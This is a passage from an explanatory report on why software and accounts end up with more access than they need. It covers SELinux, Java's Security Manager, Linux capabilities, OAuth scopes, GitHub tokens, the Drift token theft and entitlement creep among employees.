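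These figures don't show how many machines SELinux was protecting, because they count a machine as enabled even in permissive mode, when SELinux blocks nothing. Amazon Linux 2023, for example, comes with SELinux enabled in permissive mode, according to AWS's *SELinux* page. Even where SELinux enforces its policy, the targeted policy leaves many programs unconfined. The 94% is therefore an upper limit on the share of Fedora 8 machines where SELinux blocked anything, and it doesn't show how many programs the policy covered on each machine.

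### Could people write their own rules?

*Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) tested whether people could restrict a program that nobody had written rules for. The study compared SELinux with two other Linux systems, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM. AppArmor is simpler than SELinux, and its rules name files by their location instead of by label. FBAC-LSM, which Schreuders had developed, lets the user pick descriptions such as "Web Browser" or "Game", then applies permissions that an expert has already written for that kind of program.

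The researchers recruited 46 people, mostly through an Australian university's computing courses, a Linux user group and a security association, and analysed results from the 39 who finished. Each participant used all three systems in random order, after watching a video demonstration of each. Participants had about an hour with each system to restrict two programs, the Opera web browser and a Tetris-like game called KSirtet. The researchers had modified the game to behave like a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a useful one. The table shows the results for the browser, but its usability scores and times are for each system as a whole.

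| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Participants whose policy for the browser was in force | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Participants whose policy was in force and let the browser run | 3 of 31 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |
| Average time spent on the system | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |

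A score below 50 on this usability scale is generally considered unacceptable. The SELinux results might have been even worse, because the table leaves out seven participants whose machines froze at startup, apparently due to rules they had written. SELinux's tool also left each new policy in permissive mode until the user edited a file, and three participants never made their browser policy take effect.

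The game was a harder test, because AppArmor and SELinux usually suggest rules based on what a program does when it runs. If the program is malicious, the suggested rules include permissions for the attack, and the user has to notice and reject them. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains AppArmor's shorter times. Some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious.

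Among people who got an AppArmor policy working, 63% let the game read the file that stores the system's encrypted passwords, about ten times the 6% that the paper reports for FBAC-LSM. The paper puts the AppArmor figure at 74%, but that is 28 of all 38 AppArmor machines, a different base from the one used for FBAC-LSM. Eleven of those machines had no policy in force and so did not restrict the game at all. Leaving them out gives 17 of 27.

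The game produced almost no evidence about SELinux. The system came with a rule for the game that conflicted with participants' new policies, and the researchers had to discard 22 people's results before they found the problem. Only two of the remaining nine participants got a policy working. The existing rule did not block any of the malicious actions in the test.

One of the researchers had built FBAC-LSM, which is a reason for caution even though participants did not know it. The age of the tools is another. A mistake in FBAC-LSM's ready-made "Web Browser" permissions let Opera read Firefox's private data on nearly every participant's machine. An expert could fix that mistake once for everyone, whereas each mistake that participants made in their own AppArmor rules would need a separate fix.

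### Relying on the distribution's policy

Most administrators do not have to do what these participants did, because Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, come with a policy for common services. Many users never notice it. Defenders of SELinux therefore argue that turning it off is usually a mistake. *Reprint: Stop Disabling SELinux!* describes administrators who check the firewall and file permissions, get frustrated, and disable SELinux because of one denial. Doing so also turns off hundreds of other useful policies. The article recommends a tool that explains each denial in plain language and suggests commands to fix it.

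Ctrl.blog's *SELinux is unmanageable; just turn it off* gives the opposite view, from someone who had defended SELinux for years. The author complains that the distribution changes its policy without warning, and that the rules and log messages are hard to understand. Someone may install a rule from audit2allow and find six months later that an update conflicts with it, after they have forgotten what the rule did. SELinux had blocked communication between two programs on the author's mail server, causing it to send out an empty newsletter, and a test version of Fedora 36 had locked the author out of a laptop. A tiny change to the rules could take a week of study, so the author recommends leaving SELinux on until it gets in the way and then turning it off.

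These positions agree that SELinux causes little trouble while a machine's setup stays close to what the distribution's developers expected. When it doesn't, an administrator has to learn a complicated subject to make a small correction, but can turn SELinux off with one command.

Distributions increasingly rely on the supplied policy. SUSE's previous server system, SLES 15, supported SELinux but came without a policy, so customers had to build their own. SLES 16 includes the targeted policy and enforces it by default. In February 2025 openSUSE Tumbleweed, a free relative of SUSE's system, replaced AppArmor with SELinux in enforcing mode as the default for new installations. DeMaio (2025) reported in *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default* that the response was largely positive, although some users with heavily customised AppArmor rules were concerned. Fedora and Red Hat's own distribution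 also enforce SELinux by default.

The maintainer of a competing security system did not welcome the change, writing in reply to lobachevsky's comment *Ubuntu next?* (2025) that SELinux's "extreme fine grained controls" often do not suit the problem.

Software vendors sometimes override the default setting or tell customers to do so. The web-hosting product cPanel is incompatible with SELinux, and its guide *How to disable SELinux* tells customers to switch it off, although web servers were among the first programs the targeted policy protected. Chef 360, a product for managing servers, requires permissive mode. Oracle kept SELinux disabled by default on Exadata, its line of database machines, until 2025 and now installs it in permissive mode.

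Even SUSE switches the whole machine to permissive mode when a customer installs SLES 16's packages for running SAP, a widely used suite of business software. It also leaves the SAP programs unconfined, so SELinux would restrict them little even in enforcing mode. According to SUSE's *Using SELinux with SAP Workloads*, customers who run SAP's HANA database can return to enforcing mode after testing, but machines running other SAP software must stay in permissive mode. The vendor then doesn't have to make its product work with the policy, but the customer loses SELinux's protection for everything else on the machine.

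Kubernetes, a system for running software in isolated packages called containers, once gave similar advice. In *install-kubeadm*, Georgiev added a command to its installation guide that made permissive mode permanent, with a note that this was "effectively disabling" SELinux. But containers also suit SELinux, because software can label them automatically. Kubernetes' *SELinux Volume Label Changes goes GA (and likely implications in v1.37)* (2026) explains that a group of containers without a label gets a unique random one. If an attacker breaks out of one container, the label blocks access to the data of other containers on the machine. Relabelling many files can be slow, but the administrator doesn't have to write a rule for each container.

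## Why did Java drop its permission system, and why did Linux capabilities stay coarse?

SELinux applies one set of rules to a whole running program. Java's permission system, the Security Manager, could give different permissions to different pieces of code inside the same program. This was possible because Java programs run on the Java platform, a layer of software that can check a sensitive operation before carrying it out. The platform's developers permanently disabled the Security Manager in Java 24, released in March 2025. Linux's developers kept capabilities, which divide the administrator's powers into pieces, but one of the pieces grew until it was nearly as powerful as the whole.

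### How the Security Manager worked

The Security Manager dates from 1996, according to InfoQ (2021), and was built to contain applets, small programs that web browsers downloaded and ran. *JEP 411* (2021) is the proposal to retire it from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java. It says that code already on the machine could originally do anything, while applets could not reach files or the network. Java 1.2 replaced this rule with least privilege, under which every component started as untrusted and a policy file granted it specific permissions.

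Suppose that a shop's program prints invoices. It reads an order and calls a reporting library, which reads a template and calls a PDF library, which reads a font. The policy file might contain this rule:

`grant codeBase "file:/app/pdf.jar" { permission java.io.FilePermission "/fonts/-", "read"; };`

The rule lets the PDF library read everything in the fonts folder, but the invoice still won't print. When the library opens the font, the Security Manager examines the call stack, which is the chain of calls still in progress, and every component in the chain must hold the permission. The permissions in force are the ones that all three components share:

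permissions in force = shop program's ∩ reporting library's ∩ PDF library's

This check stops an untrusted applet from getting a trusted library to read a file on its behalf. It also gives permissions to components that don't need them for their own work.

| Component | What it reads itself | What it must have permission to read |
|---|---|---|
| Shop program | Orders | Orders, templates, fonts |
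| Reporting library | Templates | Templates, fonts |
| PDF library | Fonts | Fonts |

Three of these six grants are surplus. In a chain of ten such components there would be 55 grants, 45 of them surplus.

A library's developer can prevent this with the `doPrivileged` instruction, which ends the check at the library so that its callers do not need the permission. But the developer must then ensure that callers cannot abuse it, for instance by passing in the name of a secret file. OpenJDK considered such rules far too complex to interest most developers. Application developers often granted a component `AllPermission`, which covers everything, because it was easier. Elastic's *All permission check* explains that Elasticsearch, a search engine that used the Security Manager, had a check against this because running it with that permission was equivalent to disabling the Security Manager.

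### Why few developers used it

A Java policy depends on how the code works internally, so it can become wrong even when the program's purpose hasn't changed. If a new version of the PDF library saved copies of fonts to disk, all three components in the example might need permission to write files. Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager* (2021), a personal view from a member of Oracle's Java team, argues that developers therefore have to recompute and re-analyse the permissions after every update to the application or any library it uses.

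Developers could not restrict a single operation and leave the rest alone either. The policy language had no way to express "everything except reading files", so a developer who only wanted to stop a program from reading private files had to find and grant every other permission it used. OpenJDK also blamed a lack of tools for working out which permissions those were.

The stack check caused further trouble as Java programs began to split work among threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. A task handed to another thread loses its original chain of calls, so the developer has to save the permissions and restore them in the new thread. In *Customize Java security manager settings (provide ability to turn it off)*, a login plugin's developer described a library whose background threads lacked the necessary permission in Elasticsearch. The developer could not change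 the library's code and asked how to turn the Security Manager off.

Checking the whole stack also slowed programs, often unacceptably, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. Most developers never had to make their code work with it. OpenJDK's *Implement JEP 486* says that the vast majority of applications do not work if other code enables the Security Manager.

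Meanwhile, the original threat disappeared. In 2018, Oracle's version of Java stopped including the browser plugin that ran applets. Servers mostly run code that their owners trust, and attackers usually exploit that code by sending it malicious data. By OpenJDK's count, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. But Java's developers still had to test every new feature with the Security Manager, and about 1,000 methods and constructors (the routines that create objects) could fail if the caller lacked permission.

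OpenJDK deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 in 2021, and users who enabled it then saw a warning that it would be removed. Reinhold (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, announced JEP 486, a proposal to disable it completely, and again cited how rarely it was used and how much work it took to maintain. Inside Java (2024) also cited the almost total lack of feedback since the deprecation. The evidence of low use is plausible but informal. JEP 411 names a few products that came with policy files, such as Elasticsearch and the web server Tomcat, but does not count users, and people who stayed on older versions of Java never saw the warnings.

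### Microsoft's experience with .NET

The Security Manager was usually off, so Java alone cannot show whether people would have put up with its rules. Microsoft's .NET, a similar platform, is a better test because its Code Access Security applied a policy to nearly all .NET code by default. It granted permissions partly based on where the code came from.

Microsoft's *Security Policy in the v4 CLR*, written by one of the developers in 2009, describes a common problem. A programmer wrote an application on their own computer and put it on the office network, where it crashed for everyone else because code from the network received fewer permissions. The programmer could correct the policy on every colleague's machine, distribute the application another way, or rewrite it as native code, which runs directly on Windows without .NET and was outside the control of Code Access Security. The restrictions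 therefore caused crashes for honest programmers but did not stop malicious ones, who could write native code instead.

Microsoft turned the machine-wide policy off by default in .NET Framework 4. Programs that people started directly now ran with full trust, even from a network folder. Microsoft's *Security Changes in the .NET Framework 4* calls the old policy powerful but "complicated and restrictive", and directs administrators to Windows features that control which programs may run at all. Developers had also misused permission requests in their code. For example, if they used the request for optional permissions, .NET silently refused any permission they forgot to list. ITWriting's *The end of Code Access Security in Microsoft .NET* concluded that the system had been too complex for people to configure.

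Where .NET still restricted code, Microsoft reduced the options to full trust or one fixed set of limited permissions. Microsoft's *Code Access Security in ASP.NET 4 Applications* explains that earlier versions had allowed several permission sets within one application, but it was difficult to create them and then prove that .NET enforced the differences. Later versions of .NET dropped Code Access Security entirely, and Microsoft's *Code Access Security* warns that the company will not fix flaws in older versions that let code escape the restrictions.

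Low use cannot explain both withdrawals, because Microsoft's policy reached ordinary users. But both companies' developers complained of complexity, and both companies preferred to enforce restrictions outside the program.

### What the withdrawal took away

Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* recommends replacements such as containers, virtual machines and operating system restrictions. These restrict the whole Java program, including any native code it loads, so nobody has to trace calls between its components. If the shop's invoice program needs no internet access, an administrator can block that access for the whole container, whichever library tries to use it.

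But an outer barrier applies the same limits to a program and to any plugin running inside it. A search engine has to connect to other servers, so a container that allows those connections also allows them for every plugin in the same process. The developers could run each plugin as a separate process with its own limits, but they would then have to redesign how plugins exchange data with the search engine.

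Some of the few products that had used the Security Manager therefore built substitutes. *Finding Alternatives to Security Manager* (Kumar and Perkins, 2025) reports that OpenSearch, another search engine, had used it extensively to limit plugins' access to files and networks and to contain flaws in outside libraries. OpenSearch replaced it with a Java agent, a component that can insert checks into other code as that code loads. Apache Solr, a third search engine, proposed adapting that agent because, on Java 24, Solr could no longer stop a plugin from reading unauthorised files, contacting other machines, starting programs or shutting Solr down. Elasticsearch developed its own set of plugin permissions, described in Elastic's *Entitlements*.

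The removal had opponents from the start. Firmstone objected on grounds of least privilege in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*. According to the campaign site *Discuss JEP 411*, applications would expose more functions to attackers, with no replacement to limit them. Lothar Kimmeringer's company had chosen Java so that its application could run on any operating system, and he objected that relying on each system's own restrictions would defeat that purpose. Bateman (2024) replied in *New candidate JEP* by pointing to Java agents that intercept the relevant calls.

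Another critic, Loïc Mathieu, asked for something much simpler than the Security Manager. In a message quoted by Buckley (2024) in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, Mathieu sketched a block of code in which a plugin could not create threads, start other programs or shut down the application, and could open files only in its working folder. This would need four settings and no policy file. The Oracle developer who wrote in 2021 had already called plugins too narrow a use to justify keeping the Security Manager, and suggested that outside libraries could provide simpler restrictions.

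If someone tries to start a program with the Security Manager enabled, Java 24 reports an error and exits, which makes the loss obvious. But Microsoft's .NET Framework 4 let programs run and ignored any instruction in them to refuse permissions they did not need, although it warned developers who recompiled the code.

Simpler controls do not guarantee wide use. Alhindi and Hallett (2024) examined all the packages in four open-source operating systems for five mechanisms that let developers restrict their own programs, including Linux's seccomp, which Oracle recommends. Fewer than 1% of packages used any of them directly. Many more used them indirectly, through other software, and most of the protection came from work other developers had already done. Many packages may have little need for such restrictions, so the 1% does not measure neglect.

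### The miscellaneous capability in Linux

Linux has kept capabilities since 1999, when version 2.2 introduced them to divide the powers of the administrator account, known as root. A program that keeps the clock accurate can hold `CAP_SYS_TIME`, which lets it set the time without letting it read everyone's files. The standard Linux manual page, *capabilities(7)*, now lists 41 capabilities.

One of them, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, covers dozens of loosely related operations. A program that needs it to change the machine's name can also mount a disk, which attaches the disk's contents to a folder. An attacker who took over the program could mount a disk over a folder of trusted system programs and substitute malicious ones.

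Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted the places where the kernel, the core of Linux, checks for a capability. Kerrisk also did a second count that left out device drivers and code for processors other than the common x86 type, in case repetition there distorted the result. A 2019 update appears in *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"* on LWN, the Linux news site that published the article.

| Linux version | Code counted | Checks for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | All capability checks | Share |
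|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Narrower selection | 23 | 147 | 16% |
| 3.2 | Narrower selection | 167 | 552 | 30% |
| 3.2 | Whole kernel | 451 | 1,167 | 39% |
| 5.2 | Whole kernel | | | just over 45% |

In the narrower selection, checks for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` increased about sevenfold between versions 2.2 and 3.2, while checks for all other capabilities roughly tripled. These figures do not measure how many programs hold the capability or how dangerous each operation is. But as more operations require it, administrators have to grant it more often, and each grant permits all of those operations.

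Kerrisk blamed Linux's development process, in which many programmers added features independently and nobody had authority over which capability each new operation should require. A programmer bewildered by the list of capabilities could see that system administrators would use the new feature, so a capability with "admin" in its name looked like a safe choice.

One developer who had added such operations disagreed, replying that `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` was for things that did not merit their own capability. The developer reported always checking the other capabilities and almost never finding a better fit. The manual tells programmers to avoid `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` if possible, but also to avoid creating new capabilities without compelling reasons, so that the list stays manageable. It describes `CAP_SYS_PACCT`, which has a single narrow use, as probably a mistake.

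Another reader, who ran containers, preferred to put new operations under the catch-all, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. If programmers attached a new operation to an existing narrow capability, every program that already held that capability would gain the new power when the administrator updated Linux. The reader did not want to search each new kernel for such changes. Using `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` avoided the problem because administrators already knew to treat it as equivalent to root.

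Splitting the capability also helps only if the pieces are weaker than root. Several existing capabilities can each give an attacker full control in the right circumstances, and one reader argued that forty capabilities equivalent to root are no better than ten, or one. Others still found such capabilities useful against accidents, since a faulty program is unlikely to take the same steps as an attacker by chance.

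Kernel developers have given some of `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`'s functions their own capabilities. They created `CAP_SYSLOG` for the system log in Linux 2.6.37 and added three more in 2020, after Kerrisk's last count: `CAP_PERFMON` for performance monitoring, `CAP_BPF` for loading small programs into the kernel, and `CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE` for saving a running program and resuming it later. Linux still accepts `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` for the operations these three cover, to avoid breaking older software, so a program that holds it keeps the same power until someone replaces the grant with a narrower one.

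## Why do apps connected through OAuth get more access than they need?

Java and Linux check permissions on the machine where a program runs. Many apps now run on their company's servers and access a person's accounts on other services. For example, a travel app might look for flight bookings in a Gmail mailbox. OAuth is the standard way to give an app such access without giving it the password. The app requests scopes, which are named bundles of permissions, and the account's owner agrees or refuses.

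Providers such as Google define scopes that cover too much, and developers request more access than their features need. Users often cannot refuse just one part of a request, and few cancel a grant later.

### How an app gets a token

*Empirical Analysis and Privacy Implications in OAuth-based Single Sign-On Systems* (Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The travel app's developer first registers the app with Google and receives a secret that proves the app's identity. When a user clicks the button to connect a mailbox, the app sends the browser to Google with a list of scopes. The app can request only scopes that Google has defined. Google asks the user to log in and shows what the app has requested.

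If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the app with a code. The app's server sends Google the code and the app's secret, and gets back an access token, a string of characters that the server attaches to every later request for mail. Many access tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy.

When an access token expires, the user would have to approve the app again. To avoid this, the provider can issue a refresh token, which the app exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. A new token can cover only the same scopes or fewer. One approval can therefore give an app access for years. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end an app's access only if the app has not used it for six months, and a few never end it.

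### Scopes that don't fit the task

Uber has a feature that finds a traveller's itinerary in flight confirmation emails. Gmail has no scope for flight confirmations, so Uber has to request access to every message in the mailbox. If ten messages out of 20,000 concern flights, the feature needs only 0.05% of what it can read. The usage ratio would still be 1 because the app uses the one permission it holds, so the ratio can miss over-granting when a scope is coarse.

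Li and colleagues looked for this kind of excess in 62 apps from Google's Workspace marketplace, which offers add-ons for Gmail, Drive and Google's other office products. They chose both popular and obscure apps, and stopped adding apps when ten in a row revealed no new type of request. Of the 62 apps, 50 (81%) requested more data than they needed. The note-taking app Notability, for example, requested permission to read, write and delete files in every Google Drive folder in order to back up its own notes.

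The researchers could not see the apps' code, so two of them independently inferred each app's needs from its description and settled their disagreements. A description can leave out a feature that needs more access. The 81% figure comes from a small sample chosen for variety, so it is not a good estimate for the whole marketplace.

There is better evidence that the scopes a provider offers affect how much access apps request. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) looked at TravisCI and CircleCI, two services that automatically build and test programmers' code. The services requested read-only access to code stored on Bitbucket and GitLab. For the same work on GitHub, they could request only the `repo` scope, which gives full access to all of a user's public and private repositories.

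Providers can add narrower scopes, and Google Calendar now has one that lets an app see only when a person is free or busy. But apps' needs vary widely. In Li's sample, one app needs receipts attached to emails, while another needs hotel and transport bookings. Li and colleagues doubt that providers could build a scope for every such need, or that developers could learn them all.

Other developers request a broad scope even when a narrower one exists. Help Net Security's article *OAuth marketplace apps keep access after publishers vanish* reports that Offroad, which sells identity security, audited 2,890 apps on the Google Workspace and GitHub marketplaces in 2026. Offroad found that 677 apps (23%) requested at least one permission beyond their stated function. In about 90% of the flagged Workspace cases, the app requested the right kind of access but too much of it.

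Some of these developers had no alternative, because Google has no scope that lets an app edit spreadsheets, documents or calendars without also letting it delete them. But Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, said that in many of the Workspace cases a narrower scope existed and the app did not use it. In a smaller group of cases, no scope was narrow enough.

### Why developers ask for more and users agree

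Developers have a reason to request access early because a refresh token cannot add scopes. If the travel app's developer later adds a feature that puts flights in the user's calendar, every existing user has to go through a consent screen again. Requesting calendar access at the start avoids this, just as Android developers could keep updates automatic by requesting permissions before they needed them.

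Some developers also seem to request data because it is available. Morkonda and colleagues studied the 500 most popular websites in each of five countries and compared the data they requested when people logged in through Google, Facebook, Apple or LinkedIn. The same site often requested different amounts of personal data depending on the provider, and at least one option was clearly more intrusive than the others. If a site can log people in with less data from one provider, it presumably doesn't need the extra data it requests from another. Sites also tended to list the more private options last.

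The OAuth standard does not specify what happens when a user refuses, so each provider decides whether users can accept part of a request. *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that users of the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams had to accept every permission or do without the app. By default, any employee could install any app, even though an app might affect everyone in the workspace.

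Slack partly made up for this by letting apps with the scope for reading private channels read only those that someone had invited them to. Like Android's photo picker, this uses an ordinary action to grant limited access. But Slack did not apply such rules consistently. If an app used a user's personal channel to post a link to a private message, Slack displayed the message's text there, and the app could read it. Chen and colleagues found 11 existing apps with the combination of permissions needed to do this.

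Google has tried to make consent more selective. Developers can wait to request a scope until a feature needs it, and users can decline some scopes when an app requests several at once. It is unclear how many developers delay their requests this way, and neither measure helps if a single scope is too broad. For example, according to Li and colleagues, Zoom's calendar integration needs permission to view, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access.

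Asking for permission at the moment of use is also harder than on a phone, because an app's server may need data when the user is offline. But only 19 of the 62 apps Li and colleagues studied needed data on a schedule. Another 7 needed it only during setup, and 36 only when the user did something, such as saving a diagram. At least two-thirds of the apps could therefore have asked while the user was present, but they received access that also worked when the user was away.

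### What GitHub's default settings did

GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating work on code, has no consent screen. A developer writes a workflow, a file of instructions for a task such as testing every change to a program. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a temporary token for the repository. The token gets default permissions unless the developer sets them.

Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged, because they could write to the repository as well as read it. Only 900 workflows set any permissions, and 62% of those were set to read-only access.

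The 99.8% figure mostly reflects GitHub's default. GitHub (2021) introduced the setting in April 2021 and left full read and write access as the default. The researchers selected repositories from activity up to July, so most developers had had only a few months to notice the option. The researchers also didn't check which workflows needed write access. Because they found the repositories by looking for actions taken by GitHub's automation account, many of the workflows probably had a reason to change something, though not necessarily the code. An administrator could also choose a read-only default outside the workflow file, which a count of files would miss.

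In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for workflows in new organisations and in new repositories in personal accounts (GitHub, 2023). It left existing ones unchanged to avoid disrupting them. A new repository in an organisation inherits that organisation's setting, so a company that joined GitHub earlier could keep creating repositories whose workflows had write access for years. When GitHub released a tool that monitors workflows and recommends the minimum permissions, it acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still had full write access.

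*On the GitHub Actions Language* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Decan and Mens, 2026) found that developers had set permissions themselves in 32% of workflows in popular, active repositories by August 2025, and that this share had risen steadily since 2021. Some of the other workflows get the read-only default, so not all of them are over-privileged.

Even careful developers cannot make the permissions fit exactly. A workflow consists of jobs, which are made up of steps, and many steps run code written by strangers. GitHub lets a developer set permissions for a job but not for a step. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a job with three steps that checks the formatting of documents. The first step copies the repository, the second lists the files that someone proposes to change, and the third posts comments on the proposal. Only the third needs write access to the proposal, but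 the second has it too, so an attacker who took over the second step's code could approve malicious changes.

Moazen and colleagues estimated that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in popular repositories had this problem, including nearly all jobs with several analysable steps. But much of the surplus access was harmless. The researchers ran 39 of the affected jobs and recorded what each step used. They found that 38 were over-privileged, but only 14 were when they ignored permissions to read things that anyone can read in a public repository.

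A developer could put each step in a separate job, but jobs don't share files automatically, so the workflow would be harder to write and maintain. Moazen and colleagues built a system that keeps the real token away from the steps and checks each step's requests against a policy for that step. The system learns the policy by observing the workflow, and a developer should then review the policy. All but one of the jobs that worked on GitHub's standard system also worked on their system.

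### Finer permissions and their slow adoption

Programmers also create personal access tokens by hand for scripts and outside tools. The coding assistant from the first section, which had about 40 tools, had a token of the older, "classic" kind. GitHub introduced a fine-grained alternative in public beta in October 2022 (GitHub, 2022).

| | Classic token | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Broad scopes such as `repo` | More than 50 permissions, each set to no access, read, or read and write |
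| Repositories | All that the user can access | Only those the user selects |
| Organisations | Any number | One |
| Expiry | May last forever | At most 366 days by default for an organisation's data |
| Organisation's approval | Not required | Required by default |

With a fine-grained token, a programmer can let a script read a repository's list of reported problems and nothing else. But unlike with a classic token, the programmer has to select the permissions, may have to wait for an administrator's approval, and has to replace the token when it expires.

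The new tokens also couldn't do everything the old ones could. At launch they did not work with one of GitHub's two main programming interfaces, or with repositories in organisations the programmer didn't belong to. They stayed in testing until March 2025. According to GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025), millions of people had used them by then, but many organisations could not fully adopt them because GitHub did not promise full support during testing and might still make disruptive changes.

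Even then, a volunteer contributing to someone else's open-source project needed a classic GitHub token, as did anyone whose script worked across several organisations. One missing function is enough to keep a programmer on the classic token, which then gives broad access for every other task. GitHub has not removed classic tokens, although organisations can block them.

GitHub also gave up some protection to encourage developers to switch to fine-grained tokens. GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) announced that these tokens no longer had to expire when used for personal projects, because developers had said they needed this to move from classic tokens. The access these tokens grant is narrower, but it may now last indefinitely.

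Even with many permissions to choose from, apps don't always request narrow access. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) covers 1,069 apps for Microsoft 365 that together requested more than 300 different permissions. Several apps from the public marketplace requested more than 20 each. Apps that one organisation had installed tended to request fewer, perhaps because its administrators had filtered them or because they were different kinds of apps.

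Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth (RFC 9396), replaces fixed scopes with a structured description of the access an app is requesting. A shop's app could request permission to take one payment of 45 euros from a particular account, where an ordinary scope might cover all payments. The user would see the amount and the recipient, and the bank could reject any other payment.

But the provider has to define and enforce these descriptions. Li and colleagues say this is why such changes are hard to introduce. A provider must change its programming interfaces, keep existing apps working in the meantime, and give developers a long time to switch. Before Gmail could grant an app access to "flight confirmations only", Google would have to build a reliable way to recognise them.

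Li and colleagues therefore proposed filtering the data on the user's own phone or computer. Their program, OAuthHub, fetches the mail, picks out messages about flights, extracts the dates and sends only those to Uber. Google doesn't have to change anything. In a test, 100 people were 56 to 78% less likely to refuse these narrow requests than the usual broad ones, so developers might gain users by asking for less. But users have to install the program, which has the broad access, and developers who make money from the extra data have little reason to support it.

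### Apps that people forget

Offroad's audit also checked the apps' publishers. For 206 of the 2,890 apps, the publisher's website no longer worked. For 89, anyone could buy the publisher's lapsed domain from an ordinary registrar. The buyer could then send email in the publisher's name, or use account-recovery messages to take over the app and the access its users had granted.

Google and GitHub check publishers before they list an app, but Shteyn said they checked too little afterwards. Offroad reported its findings to both companies, and neither treated them as a security flaw needing immediate action. Two weeks later, nobody had fixed or removed any of the reported apps. The audit does not show that criminals had taken over any of them, and some may have few active users. But more than 180,000 organisations had authorised one app in the audit, a backup product with access to every file,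 email, calendar event and contact. Five commercial security services had flagged the web address of the app's publisher as suspicious.

Automatic expiry removes only some forgotten grants. GitHub deletes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. But a rule like this would not remove an app that checks a mailbox every hour, even if the person who connected it has forgotten about it. Suspending a former employee's account also does not normally revoke the access of apps they connected, according to *The access you forgot you granted*, a report by Material Security, which sells protection against such risks.

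Companies can decide for their employees which apps to connect and how much access to grant. *Controlling Cross-App Data Sprawl in Google Workspace*, by Grechko, Hennessey and Clinton, describes how their employer Okta, which sells login and access systems, blocks new connections by default. An employee must give a business reason, and a review team often reduces the scopes before approving an app. Each approved app has an owner responsible for it.

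This addresses several of the causes at once, but it takes work. Okta has blocked thousands of attempts, most of which involved small scripts its own staff had written to extend Google's spreadsheets and calendars. Grechko and colleagues also point out that other software companies may not offer the controls Google does, and that few security teams could manage such controls separately for hundreds of products.

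### What narrower scopes could have prevented in the Drift theft

In August 2025 thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thieves exported large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*).

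Narrower scopes could have reduced what the thieves took from each company. They retrieved records of accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. A sales tool plausibly needs the first two, but it's less obvious that it needs every support case, and customers may have pasted passwords into those. A narrower grant did limit the theft of email. The thieves' tokens for Drift's email integration opened only the few Google accounts that people had specifically connected, not other mailboxes at the same companies.

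Narrower scopes would not have protected the records that Drift did need, because scopes determine which records an app can read, but usually not how many it can copy in a day or who is using the token. They also would not have reduced the number of victims. Another Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the thieves access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. Removing unused grants would have helped only former customers.

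*The app you forgot about is still reading your email* (Security Point Break, 2026), a blog post, describes a more recent case in which a grant was both broad and forgotten. At least one employee of the web-hosting company Vercel had connected the AI tool Context.ai to Google Workspace and chosen "Allow All". The token still worked when attackers obtained it, and they used it to get into Vercel's internal systems and then its customers' systems. A seller whose identity is unverified offered what was supposedly the stolen data for $2 million.

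Broad access carries a risk besides theft when the connected app uses AI. Offroad counted 49 AI-powered apps with broad permission to change things in people's accounts. An ordinary app with permission to send email usually sends it because the user clicked a button or set up a rule. In an AI app, a model's output may determine what is sent, when and to whom, but the consent screen shows the same permission for both.

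## Why do employees and cloud accounts accumulate access?

Employees can become over-privileged when their work changes, because companies give them new entitlements (permissions held by an employee, account or service in an organisation) but often leave the old ones in place. Programs that run in the cloud also have accounts, and many keep their permissions long after anyone has stopped using them.

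### One employee's entitlements

Suppose Anna joins a bank's supplier payments team and gets the 40 entitlements her job requires. She then gets 15 more for a four-month project, and nobody removes them when it ends. Later she moves to a team that corrects payment records, where she needs 50 entitlements and already has 10 of them. Her manager doesn't know which others she needs, so he asks IT to copy the profile of the colleague with the most access, who has 120.

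| Event | Entitlements held | Entitlements needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna joins the payments team | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| She starts the project | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| The project ends | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| She transfers and gets a copied profile | 165 | 50 | 115 |
| A new colleague gets a copy of Anna's profile | 165 | 50 | 115 |

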